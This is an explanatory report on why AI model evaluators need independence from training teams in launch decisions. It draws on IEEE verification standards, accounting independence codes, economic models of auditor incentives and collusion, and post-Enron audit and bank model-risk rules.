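# Independence of Evaluators from Model Training Teams in AI Launch Decisions

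## What a launch decision is and what makes an evaluator independent

A launch decision is a company's decision to release a new or updated AI model to users, or to start using it internally. Before deciding, the company normally wants to know what the model can do, how it fails and whether someone could use it to do serious harm. An evaluator is a person, team or organisation that tests the model to answer these questions and reports whether it is ready. The training team builds and tunes the model and benefits when it ships. An evaluator is independent to the extent that the training team, and the managers who share its interest in shipping, cannot distort what the evaluator looks for, finds or reports.

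The definition of a launch decision should cover use inside the company because companies often use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public.

### One release, step by step

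Take an imaginary but fairly ordinary release, with a launch date of 1 October. Companies differ in the details.

Work began months earlier with training. Engineers fed the model an enormous amount of text and code and adjusted its internal numbers until it was good at predicting what comes next. At this stage, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training turns it into a product. Staff show it examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that score well. The scores come from human raters, other models, or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. Post-training shapes much of the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses.

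During training, the training team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. On 5 September the evaluators receive one. Some of their tests are automatic and finish within hours. Others take weeks because specialists have to prepare them and read the results. For example, biologists might probe whether the model would help someone make a weapon, or the model might work for days on a computer-security task. On 18 September the training team, unhappy that the model refuses too many harmless requests, trains it a little further and produces a new checkpoint, but the launch date doesn't move. The evaluators can repeat the slow tests and miss the date, or repeat only the quick ones and argue that the earlier results from the slow tests still apply. Often they do, since the two checkpoints are similar, but that is a judgement call, and the training team is best placed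 to say how much has changed because it made the changes.

In the last week of September, the evaluators write up their results and recommend launching, launching with conditions (such as a filter on questions about pathogens), or waiting. A committee of senior staff may discuss the recommendation. Then an executive, often the chief executive, decides.

Suppose the recommendation is to delay a launch by three weeks. If a rival releases first, the training team may lose its lead, some of the credit and perhaps part of its bonus. Sales staff have promised customers a launch date. The executive gives up fairly certain, near-term revenue to avoid a harm that may never happen. The evaluators can produce a better report, but they will be seen as having held up the launch and will get no credit if the model turns out to be harmless. Users and bystanders benefit most from the delay if the model is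 dangerous and lose three weeks of a useful tool if it isn't, but they aren't at the meeting where the decision is made.

Most people involved in a launch decision would rather the evaluators finished on time. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish or soften an evaluation because the company has fixed a release date, and it can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Banks have a similar problem. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) relays the criticism that bank staff who take risks have historically had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing those risks.

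### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Decades ago, engineers of spacecraft and weapons systems addressed a version of this problem with independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an organisation separate from the developer checks the software. Standard 1012 from the engineers' association IEEE (2005) defines IV&V by three kinds of independence, and *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, uses the same three. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard.

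Technical independence means that evaluators choose their own questions, methods and tools. IEEE asks for staff who took no part in development and who work out for themselves what problem the software should solve. The main worry is honest error rather than dishonesty. A developer who has misunderstood a requirement will write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the software will pass. Tools can hide errors too, so IEEE wants evaluators to have their own or, where a second version would cost too much, to test the shared ones before relying on them. In an AI company, the shared tool might be the program that grades the model's answers. If the training team used that grader to assign rewards during post-training, the model has been trained to score well on it, so a high score is weak evidence.

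Managerial independence means that evaluators report to someone who is not responsible for the product or its schedule. Under IEEE's definition, such evaluators choose which parts of the system to examine, set their own schedule, and send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without the developers' prior approval. IEEE also counts the choice of techniques as part of managerial independence, though it fits at least as well under technical independence. The freedom over timing is limited. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, the checkers schedule their own activities, but within the schedule of the whole system. An AI evaluator with that much independence would still have to finish by 30 September.

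IEEE considers an evaluator financially independent when an organisation other than the developer controls the evaluation budget, so that nobody can divert that money to fixing the product. For AI evaluators, the definition must also cover salaries, shares in the company and the hope of another contract. Their pay, budget and future work should not depend on the people they judge or on the result.

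An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, so the National Academies committee counted it as managerially independent. The committee did not count it as financially independent, because part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme. IEEE also describes "integrated" checkers, who have their own management and budget but work side by side with the developers so that their findings arrive quickly. They give up some technical independence as a result. An embedded evaluator at an AI company, meaning an outsider who works inside it with nearly an employee's access, is in much the same position. IEEE uses "embedded" differently, to mean the developer's own staff who check the work alongside their colleagues and have minimal independence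 of any kind.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The international code of ethics for accountants divides independence into two parts. Its publisher, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), says more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or reference the code. IESBA (2024) defines independence of mind as a state of mind in which a person can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the person's integrity or objectivity had suffered.

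An evaluator who holds a lot of company shares may still judge a model with complete honesty, which would make her independent in fact but not in appearance. An outside tester with no ties to the company appears independent, but he isn't in fact if he is so impressed by its researchers that he accepts their explanations without checking them. Appearance matters as well as fact because nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, often not even the evaluator, so readers deciding how far to trust a report can judge only by the circumstances. NASA accordingly forbids perceived as well as actual conflicts of interest between developer and checker.

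IESBA sorts the circumstances that endanger independence into five threats. The AI examples here are illustrations:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the judgement. An evaluator's shares will be worth more if the launch goes well.
- Self-review: someone judges work that they did or helped to design. A researcher devises the training that teaches a model to refuse questions about pathogens, and then runs the test of whether it refuses.
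- Advocacy: someone promotes an employer's or client's position until their objectivity suffers. The head of evaluations spends the summer telling legislators that the company's models are the safest available, and in September has to sign a report on the next one.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship breeds sympathy. After three years at neighbouring desks, an evaluator accepts the training team's word that an alarming result is a bug in the test.
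- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. An outside evaluator hears that the company "may need to rethink" its access after a harsh report.

One circumstance can create several threats, as the shares would if the evaluator also feared being dismissed and losing them. IESBA's definition of self-review also covers relying on work that a colleague in the same organisation did earlier. Under that definition, an in-house evaluator faces the threat every time she accepts the training team's account of what changed between two checkpoints, even if she has never trained a model herself.

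An accountant can face a threat to independence without being biased. Under the code, the accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed third party would find the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant removes its cause, adds a safeguard such as a second reviewer, or gives up the job. The useful part for AI evaluators is checking for each named threat separately, because an arrangement that addresses one often leaves another in place. For example, moving evaluators to a different building reduces the threat from familiarity with the training team but not the threat from owning shares in the company.

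### Degrees of separation

Companies can put more or less distance between the evaluator and the training team. The usual way to describe arrangements inside a company is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks as they work. The second is the specialists in risk, security or compliance who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both for the board of directors. The IIA revised the model in July 2026 (IIA, 2026) but kept its core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

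| Who tests or checks | Whom they answer to | Who controls their pay or budget | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training team itself | The executive responsible for the release | The same executive | First line |
| A separate team under the same executive | The same executive, through another manager | The same executive | First or second line |
| A team with its own reporting line | A risk or safety executive, sometimes the board as well | Senior management | Second line |
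| Internal audit | The board | The board | Third line |
| An outside evaluator | Its own directors | Whoever pays its fees or grants | Outside the company |
| A regulator | The government, under a statute | The legislature | Outside the company |

A training team that tests its own model knows the model best and can fix faults quickly, but it is reviewing its own work. Giving the tests to a separate team under the same executive brings in people who didn't train the model. However, that executive still writes both teams' performance reviews and can move the evaluators' staff and computing time to repairs when a launch runs into trouble. IEEE warns of this diversion of resources where developers control the checkers' budget. The National Academies committee adds that peer pressure can affect whether internal checkers report on time, and that a shared culture leads both teams to overlook the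 same things.

An evaluation team with its own reporting line can take a disagreement past the executive who wants to ship, so that only someone more senior can overrule it. But in the version of the model that preceded the 2026 revision, the IIA wrote that second-line staff who support and challenge management's decisions are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. An AI company's safety team also may not belong in the second line. Schuett observed that such teams rarely regarded themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies against giving them that job. A safety team that helps with post-training is doing first-line work, even if the organisation chart places it in the second line.

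Internal audit gets its independence from the board, which approves its plan of work, hires and fires its head, and can meet with the head without management present. Its natural task is to check the process, by asking whether the evaluators tested the checkpoint that shipped and whether anyone removed a finding from their report. It can also commission tests of the model. Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies had internal audit teams, which often neglected the risks AI poses to society, and that medium-sized research labs usually had none.

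Outside evaluators are not part of the company's hierarchy, but the company may pay them, decides what they can see, and may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from their published report. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. A regulator depends least on the company's goodwill because its powers come from law, but it still needs staff who understand the models, and it gets much of its information from the companies.

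### Competence, access and effect

These degrees of independence don't measure how good an evaluation is. Brundage and colleagues treat independence, expertise and access as separate requirements. An academic group with no ties to the company and five days with the public version of a chatbot is about as independent as an evaluator can be, but it may have no way to learn how the company ran its own tests or whether someone toned down a bad result. The training team has ample access and skill, but it also has strong reasons to want a favorable result.

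More distance can make the other two harder to get. Schuett notes that, compared with internal auditors, outside auditors may lack context, companies may hesitate to show them sensitive projects, and their audits typically capture only a moment. Critics of the three lines model say that second-line staff, who work inside the company, often lack the skill to challenge the first line and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, so its popularity is a weak reason to copy it. The IIA insists that independence does not mean isolation and wants regular contact between auditors and managers.

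An evaluator can have all three kinds of independence, plus skill and full access, and the chief executive can still read its damning report and disregard it. IEEE's rules guarantee that findings reach the managers but do not oblige the managers to act on them. To bind the managers, an evaluator needs stop authority, which is the power to prevent a launch and not just the right to advise against it.

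The three lines model is a reason not to give the most independent people in a company the authority to stop a launch. According to the IIA, internal audit stays independent by not taking decisions that belong to management and by declining to vouch for activities it recently ran. An auditor who could block a launch would be taking part in the launch decision, and could not afterwards give the board a disinterested view of whether the decision was sound. One way around this is to give second-line evaluators the veto and have internal audit check how they use it, but the veto would then be held by people whom the IIA does not regard as fully independent.

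## Theory: why dependent evaluators report too little, and what separation costs

An evaluator can fail by missing a fault or by finding it and keeping quiet. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo put both failures into one definition. The quality of an audit, she proposed, is the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

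quality = P(find the fault) × P(report it, once found)

For a launch decision, the breach becomes a serious fault in the model. The numbers below are invented.

| Evaluators | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training team's own testers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Outsiders with thin access | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Outsiders with deep access | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

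The training team's testers find most faults but don't report most of what they find. Outside evaluators with limited access find few faults and report nearly all of them, so the two groups report almost the same share of all faults. Quality is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it, so improving one raises quality more when the other is high. Ten more percentage points of discovery add nine points of quality for an evaluator who reports 90% of her findings, but only four for one who reports 40%.

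By the same formula, replacing the training team's testers with outsiders increases the chance that a fault is reported only if the outsiders can find more than about 36% of faults, since 0.36 × 0.9 is roughly 0.32. If a company uses both the insiders and the thin-access outsiders, and the two groups miss faults independently of each other, at least one group reports a given fault 53% of the time, still less than the 63% for outsiders with deep access. The true figure for the combined groups is probably below 53%, because a fault that is hard for one group to find tends to be hard for the other.

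Quality in this sense determines how far a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a serious fault. Suppose one model in five has such a fault and evaluators never raise false alarms. A clean report from the training team's testers lowers the chance from 20% to 14.5%, while one from the outsiders with deep access lowers it to 8.5%.

Real evaluators do raise false alarms, and most faults in AI models are matters of degree. The chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it also affect each other. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, complained that DeAngelo was vague about why an auditor's financial incentives should change the chance of discovering a fault. For AI evaluators, a likely explanation is that a tester who expects trouble for reporting a fault has little reason to spend a week looking for it.

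### The value of next year's contract

In another 1981 paper, DeAngelo asked what makes an auditor reluctant to report. As Simunic and Stein retell the argument, DeAngelo assumed that an audit costs more in the first year, while the auditor learns the client's business. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below their first-year cost and expect to recover the loss later, when the work costs less. An auditor might lose $30,000 in the first year and then earn $15,000 a year above cost (again invented figures). If the client leaves after a harsh report, the auditor loses those later earnings, which gives the client leverage even if it never mentions leaving.

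DeAngelo also identified an incentive to report honestly. If the public catches an auditor being soft on one client, she may lose the others, so a large client list works like a bond that she forfeits for cheating. Suppose each client is worth one unit of future income and the public has a 20% chance of discovering a soft report. An auditor with ten clients who reports softly to keep one of them risks an expected loss of 1.8 units from the other nine, so she does better to report honestly. With three clients, the expected loss is only 0.4 units, less than the one unit she keeps by being soft.

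Only a handful of companies lead in AI, so an evaluator who specialises in their models looks more like the auditor with three clients. The argument also applies to an evaluator who takes no money from the company, because she may still need access to its next model and the staff contacts, publications and grants that early access brings. The bond may also be weaker. Audit clients leave a discredited auditor because they are paying for credibility with investors. If AI companies care less about credibility than about avoiding trouble, an evaluator who reports harshly on one company could lose access to the rest, and the bond would push her toward softer reports.

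Economists have disputed the argument even for auditors. Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the large first-year learning cost on which it rests. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether the Big Five accounting firms went easier on important clients in their local offices, where one client can matter a great deal. Among 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that mattered more to their auditor's office were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis explain that a bad audit of a big client brings bigger lawsuits and does more damage to the firm's reputation. (Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, which raises a small concern about the study's own appearance of independence.) Their explanation applies to AI only where someone can sue the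 evaluator over a soft report, or at least find out about it.

Future income can even support honesty if the right person controls it. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled a company's owner, manager and auditor, and concluded that low first-year fees combined with legal liability can be an efficient contract for preventing collusion. The danger for an AI evaluator is that the people she judges, or their boss, decide whether to hire her again. Experimenters have since tested whether this kind of control affects reporting by varying who chooses and pays the evaluator.

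### Favours between the evaluator and the training team

An evaluator on a fixed salary, with no contract to lose, can still be too lenient. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* studies an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can't judge their quality in time to base pay on it, so a supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults.

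If the supervisor and the worker can't trade favours, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the supervisor reports many faults. If they can trade favours, the supervisor may have a reason to lie. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $1,000. Both are then better off if the worker gives the supervisor a favour he values, at a cost of less than $1,000, in exchange for a clean report. In the extreme case, where the owner sees only delivery, the supervisor's reports become worthless and she would do better not to hire him.

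The favours are rarely cash. Tirole's examples include workers who spare their foreman trouble in the workshop and defence contractors who hire the officials who used to oversee them. At an AI company, the favour might be a recommendation for a transfer to the training team or help getting computing time. Nobody has to propose a deal, because repeated dealings enforce the exchange. Tirole therefore expects collusion to get easier the longer the two sides work together. Organisations can rotate supervisors or bring in consultants, whose short stays leave little time for favours to build up. But consultants are expensive and often see less, so using them to reduce collusion also makes problems less likely to be found.

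Another remedy is to bind supervisors with impersonal rules that leave them little to bargain with. For example, a rule could require evaluators to run every test on a list and send all the results to the board. But this rule is bad at catching faults that nobody anticipated when writing the list.

Collusion can also happen before the inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the supervisor agrees not to monitor. In the model, the owner can ignore this possibility if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. An automatic test that finishes overnight meets that condition, but a month of testing with specialist biologists is much less likely to. If an evaluator quietly drops the longer test from the plan, there is no bad result for anyone to find.

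In Tirole's model, the owner wants to hear about faults, but an executive with a launch date may not. If so, the model applies one level up, with the executive as a party to the collusion and the board or the public as the owner who receives a report that omits the faults.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

A company can give its evaluators, or a committee that hears them, the right to stop a launch. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority, and they show how easily someone can have the first without the second. In their model, a subordinate searches for a project to propose, and his superior chooses how much effort to spend on checking the options herself. If her checks succeed, she picks the project she likes best. If they fail, she approves his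 proposal, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing, and she might do worse by choosing a project without information.

Suppose the subordinate makes a proposal 90% of the time and the superior becomes informed 20% of the time. His proposal then goes through unexamined in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8), although she has the right to refuse it every time. A superior with too many projects to oversee checks each one less and approves more of them by default.

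Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will earn money until a rival's better one appears. Each day of checking costs a day of earnings but gives the superior some chance of discovering a better option, which is worth more the longer the product has left to earn. When the product's life is short, the expected benefit of checking shrinks while the daily cost stays the same, so she stops checking sooner, or never starts if she trusts the subordinate enough. For the same reason, even a rational committee with three days left before a deadline reads the summary and approves.

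They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose project would fail a close review might submit it late on purpose. Lateness would then be a reason to check harder. A training team that produces a new checkpoint twelve days before launch may have good reasons, but its evaluators can't easily tell whether it does.

Aghion and Tirole's assumption that an unexamined proposal is better than nothing is the weak point when their model is applied to AI launches. They briefly consider the case where one of the options would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can verify, she should withhold approval until he has ruled that option out. Formal authority therefore has some force even when the person holding it knows little, provided that the default is no launch and the training team carries the burden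 of proof.

Formal authority can also reduce the information an evaluator receives. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides' aims are far apart, a subordinate does better to withhold what he knows, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A training team may therefore tell an evaluator with a veto less about what it changed. A right to inspect training records would help, and so would a history of reasonable decisions, since a subordinate has less reason to withhold information as he comes to trust his superior.

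### One investigator or two advocates

If a company asks one team to gather the evidence both for and against a launch, the team may gather only one side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why in *Advocates*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) briefly restate the reasoning in *Sequential Advocacy*.

A company deciding whether to launch a model might have three options: a wide release, a delay, or a compromise such as release to a few customers. Evidence that the model is reliable favours the wide release, and evidence of danger favours the delay. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the company compromises. The company can't verify how much effort people put into searching for evidence, and it can't base a contract on the evidence they find, so it can reward them only according to the decision.

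Suppose each search succeeds 60% of the time and a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the company does something other than compromise. If she searches in one direction, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. If she searches in both, she does twice the work and her chance falls to 48%, because 36% of the time she finds evidence on each side and the two cancel out. Rewarding compromises instead would give her a bonus for not searching at all.

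Hiring two advocates solves the problem. One earns a bonus only for a wide release and the other only for a delay. Each earns her bonus when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

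Applied to a launch, this argument supports having the training team make the case for release and a separate team make the case against it. It also suggests that the separate team can be useful without being neutral. But few companies would pay a bonus for a delay. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker follows the evidence and that advocates can't hide what they find, whereas a training team can leave an embarrassing result out of its presentation.

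A training team also usually has more staff and computing time than the evaluators, and it knows the model far better. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) compares courts that leave the evidence to the parties with courts whose judges have more power to limit the parties' bias. The first system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched, but the second does better once one party has more than a fairly moderate advantage in costs or resources. If the comparison carries over to launches, the executive or board should ask questions and order tests of its own instead of just listening to both sides. Letting the evaluators cross-examine the training team may not be enough. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* finds that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes a court's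 decisions worse.

Beniers and colleagues also show that a company pays less when its advocates search one after the other, because it can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first has found. Searching in sequence takes longer or, if time is limited, finds less. AI companies that test a model after training it already work in this order, and if the launch date is fixed, the evaluators are the ones who run out of time.

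### How often to block

Someone with the authority to stop launches can block too few or too many. Let *p* be the chance that a launch causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm and *D* the loss from a delay long enough to prevent it, including what users lose by waiting. If everyone's interests count, the company should block the launch when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. But the person who decides will weigh only the harm she must answer for and the share of the delay's losses that falls on her.

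With invented figures of $1 billion for the harm and $20 million for the delay:

| Who decides | Delay cost she bears | Harm she answers for | She blocks if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears all of both | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| An executive judged mainly on sales | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| An evaluator judged mainly on accidents | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% |
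| Someone who bears a tenth of each | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |

The executive launches at a 5% chance of harm, even though the expected harm of $50 million is well above the cost of waiting. The evaluator blocks at a 1% chance, even though the expected harm is only half the cost of waiting. A decider who bears only delay costs never blocks, and one who bears only blame for harm always blocks. As the last row shows, someone can decide well without bearing the full cost of a catastrophe, as long as her shares of the two costs are equal.

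Equal shares are hard to arrange. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so its owners will underweight the worst outcomes under any contract. Delay also hurts an in-house evaluator somewhat, since her colleagues resent it and she may own company stock, so it isn't obvious whether her threshold will be too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that someone knows *p* and that waiting removes the danger. If three more weeks of work would only cut the chance of harm from 5% to 4%, the delay would prevent $10 million of expected harm, which doesn't justify its $20 million cost.

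Taking away the evaluator's veto doesn't remove the disagreement. Beniers and colleagues cite a result by Crawford and Sobel (1982) that communication improves as the preferences of adviser and decider get closer. An adviser who would block a launch at a 0.2% risk, reporting to an executive who would block at 20%, has a reason to make a 5% risk sound like 25%. The executive knows this, and so has a reason to give less weight to what the adviser reports.

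### Choosing the kindest of several honest evaluators

Even if every evaluator is honest and unpressured, a company can get a flattering report by asking several evaluators and publishing only the most favorable report.

Suppose three evaluators score a model's safety, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. All three will score the model too low one time in eight, so the highest score is usually too high. On average it exceeds the truth by 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations for the highest of two scores and 1.54 for the highest of ten.

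Suppose a model's true score is 70, the pass mark is 75, and evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of 10. A single evaluator would pass the model 31% of the time. If the company could choose the highest of three evaluators' scores, the model would pass 67% of the time.

The bias shrinks when evaluators make the same mistakes, as they might if they all rely on the same public tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best of three reports is too favourable by 0.60 standard deviations. The bias grows again if evaluators realise that the company publishes only the most favourable report and start competing to write it. Few evaluators have the skill and access to test a frontier model, which limits how much a company can shop among them. But a company can do the same with a single evaluator by having her test ten checkpoints, or run one test ten ways, and publishing only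 the best result.

Readers who know how many reports the company commissioned can correct for the selection. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in which a sophisticated decision-maker draws conclusions from what interested parties leave out, while an unsophisticated one learns only what they choose to tell him. The public can't draw such conclusions about a report it doesn't suspect exists. A duty to register each evaluation before it starts would let the public know about every report. Publishing all three scores would also give readers a more accurate estimate, because the average of three independent scores has an error 58% as large as that of one.

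## The rules that audit, medicine and software adopted

Auditors, drug makers and software engineers have all had to decide who appoints and pays a checker, what the checker may see, and what the checker may stop. In most cases regulators or lawmakers wrote the rules after a scandal or a disaster, and the rules tend to be strictest about whatever went wrong.

### Enron and its auditor

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, when it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Its managers had moved debts and losses into partnerships that did not appear in its accounts, and the chief financial officer ran some of those partnerships himself. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited and approved the accounts.

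Andersen also sold Enron other services. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work and helped design Enron's most complex transactions from the start. Enron called this an "integrated audit", and members of its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, said it had reassured them. In 2001, Andersen concluded that an accounting method it had advocated for a group of transactions known as the Raptors broke the rules. The correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

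The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen's staff expressed many misgivings to one another about Enron's accounting but went along with it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors said they had not known about the misgivings or Bass's removal. The board's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but most of the members whom investigators interviewed had never contacted the firm outside an official meeting. A senator asked the committee's former chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to volunteer that it was too close to management. He said no: "They would not last very long if they did that." In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen was quite likely to find the fault but unlikely to report it.

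A law meant to expose such problems had existed since 1995. Under section 78j-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, an auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company does nothing, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. stock market regulator. If the board does not, the auditor must send the SEC its report within one more business day, even if the auditor resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over the report's contents.

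These protections are strong, but they start only once the auditor recognises a possible illegal act. An auditor who decides that the accounts are aggressive but lawful never triggers them. A duty on AI evaluators to escalate "serious" risks would have the same gap, because the evaluator under pressure would also judge which risks are serious.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC Rule 2-01

Congress answered Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Its biggest change was to make a listed company's audit committee responsible for appointing the auditor, setting the auditor's pay and settling disagreements between the auditor and management. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. (Enron had paid one of its directors $493,914 for consulting in 2000.) The company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate for the audit.

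The company still pays the auditor, but the executives who produced the figures can no longer punish the auditor by cutting the fee or hiring someone friendlier. At an AI company, the equivalent would be for a committee of outside directors, rather than the head of research, to choose the outside evaluator and approve the contract.

The Act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit, management functions and investment banking. The ban reduces the income that a client can use as leverage and keeps auditors from reviewing their own work. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other unlisted services if the client's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors, and the Act does not limit how much they earn from these services.

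Behind the bans are four principles, which open Rule 2-01 in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. The regulator asks whether a relationship or service

- gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest,
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work,
- has the auditor act as the client's management or employee, or
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

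The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The four principles omit two of IESBA's five threats, familiarity and intimidation, but American law deals with them elsewhere. Partner rotation addresses familiarity, and the Act's section on improper influence over audits addresses intimidation by forbidding a company's officers and directors to coerce or mislead the auditor.

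Members of an audit team may not own any shares in the client, and neither may their spouses or dependants, or any partner in the lead partner's office. The fee may not depend on the result, and no audit partner may earn a bonus for selling the client other services. An AI company's in-house evaluators would break these rules just by being employees, so the rules are more useful as a checklist for outside evaluators. For example, an outside evaluator who used to work at an AI company may still hold its shares or options, possibly worth more than she will ever earn from testing.

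The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and, under the SEC rule, stay away for another five. Other partners with a significant role may serve for seven years and must then take two off. Congress had considered making companies change the whole firm. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) recounts that heavy lobbying by the accounting industry reduced this to rotating partners. It also quotes an accounting professor, Richard Hatfield, who saw little to gain from rotating firms as well. Rotating partners breaks up friendships, but the new partner inherits the firm's interest in keeping the client. Rotating individuals is probably the only workable version for AI evaluation, since a company that had to change evaluating organisations every few years would soon run out of competent ones.

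Sarbanes-Oxley also restricts auditors' moves to jobs with their clients. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit as an employee of the firm within the previous year. The largest accounting firms must make staff disclose job negotiations with a client, take them off the audit immediately and review the work they did on it. This last rule matters because staff may be tempted to favour a client while still negotiating a job there. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI auditors in both directions, plus standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

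An auditor cannot forbid a company to do anything, but it can refuse to certify the accounts. The SEC generally doesn't accept annual accounts that the auditor has rejected, so a refusal soon puts a listed company in trouble with its regulator and its lenders. Refusal has this effect only because the law requires the auditor's signature.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. It later proposed to rescind that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*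 that the amended quality control standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Other parts of the post-Enron settlement are also under pressure. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most listed companies from having an outside auditor test their internal controls, a requirement managers have long resented as costly, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). That month the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the PCAOB could revise or drop its own ethics rules, some of which conflict with newer SEC ones. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026), he denies wanting to weaken independence, and he may well be right that some rules are duplicated. Still, these checks are hard to defend a quarter of a century after Enron, because companies pay for them every year and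 nobody sees the scandals they prevent.

### Effective challenge of bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their own potential losses. Many of these models proved badly wrong in the financial crisis of 2008. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, based on the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. According to the letter, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

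*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the version used by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gives the fullest account of what supervisors wanted. It says the people who validate a model should generally have had no part in developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes. Their pay should reflect the quality of their reviews. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and a manager with enough standing to get problems fixed. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. If the problems are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

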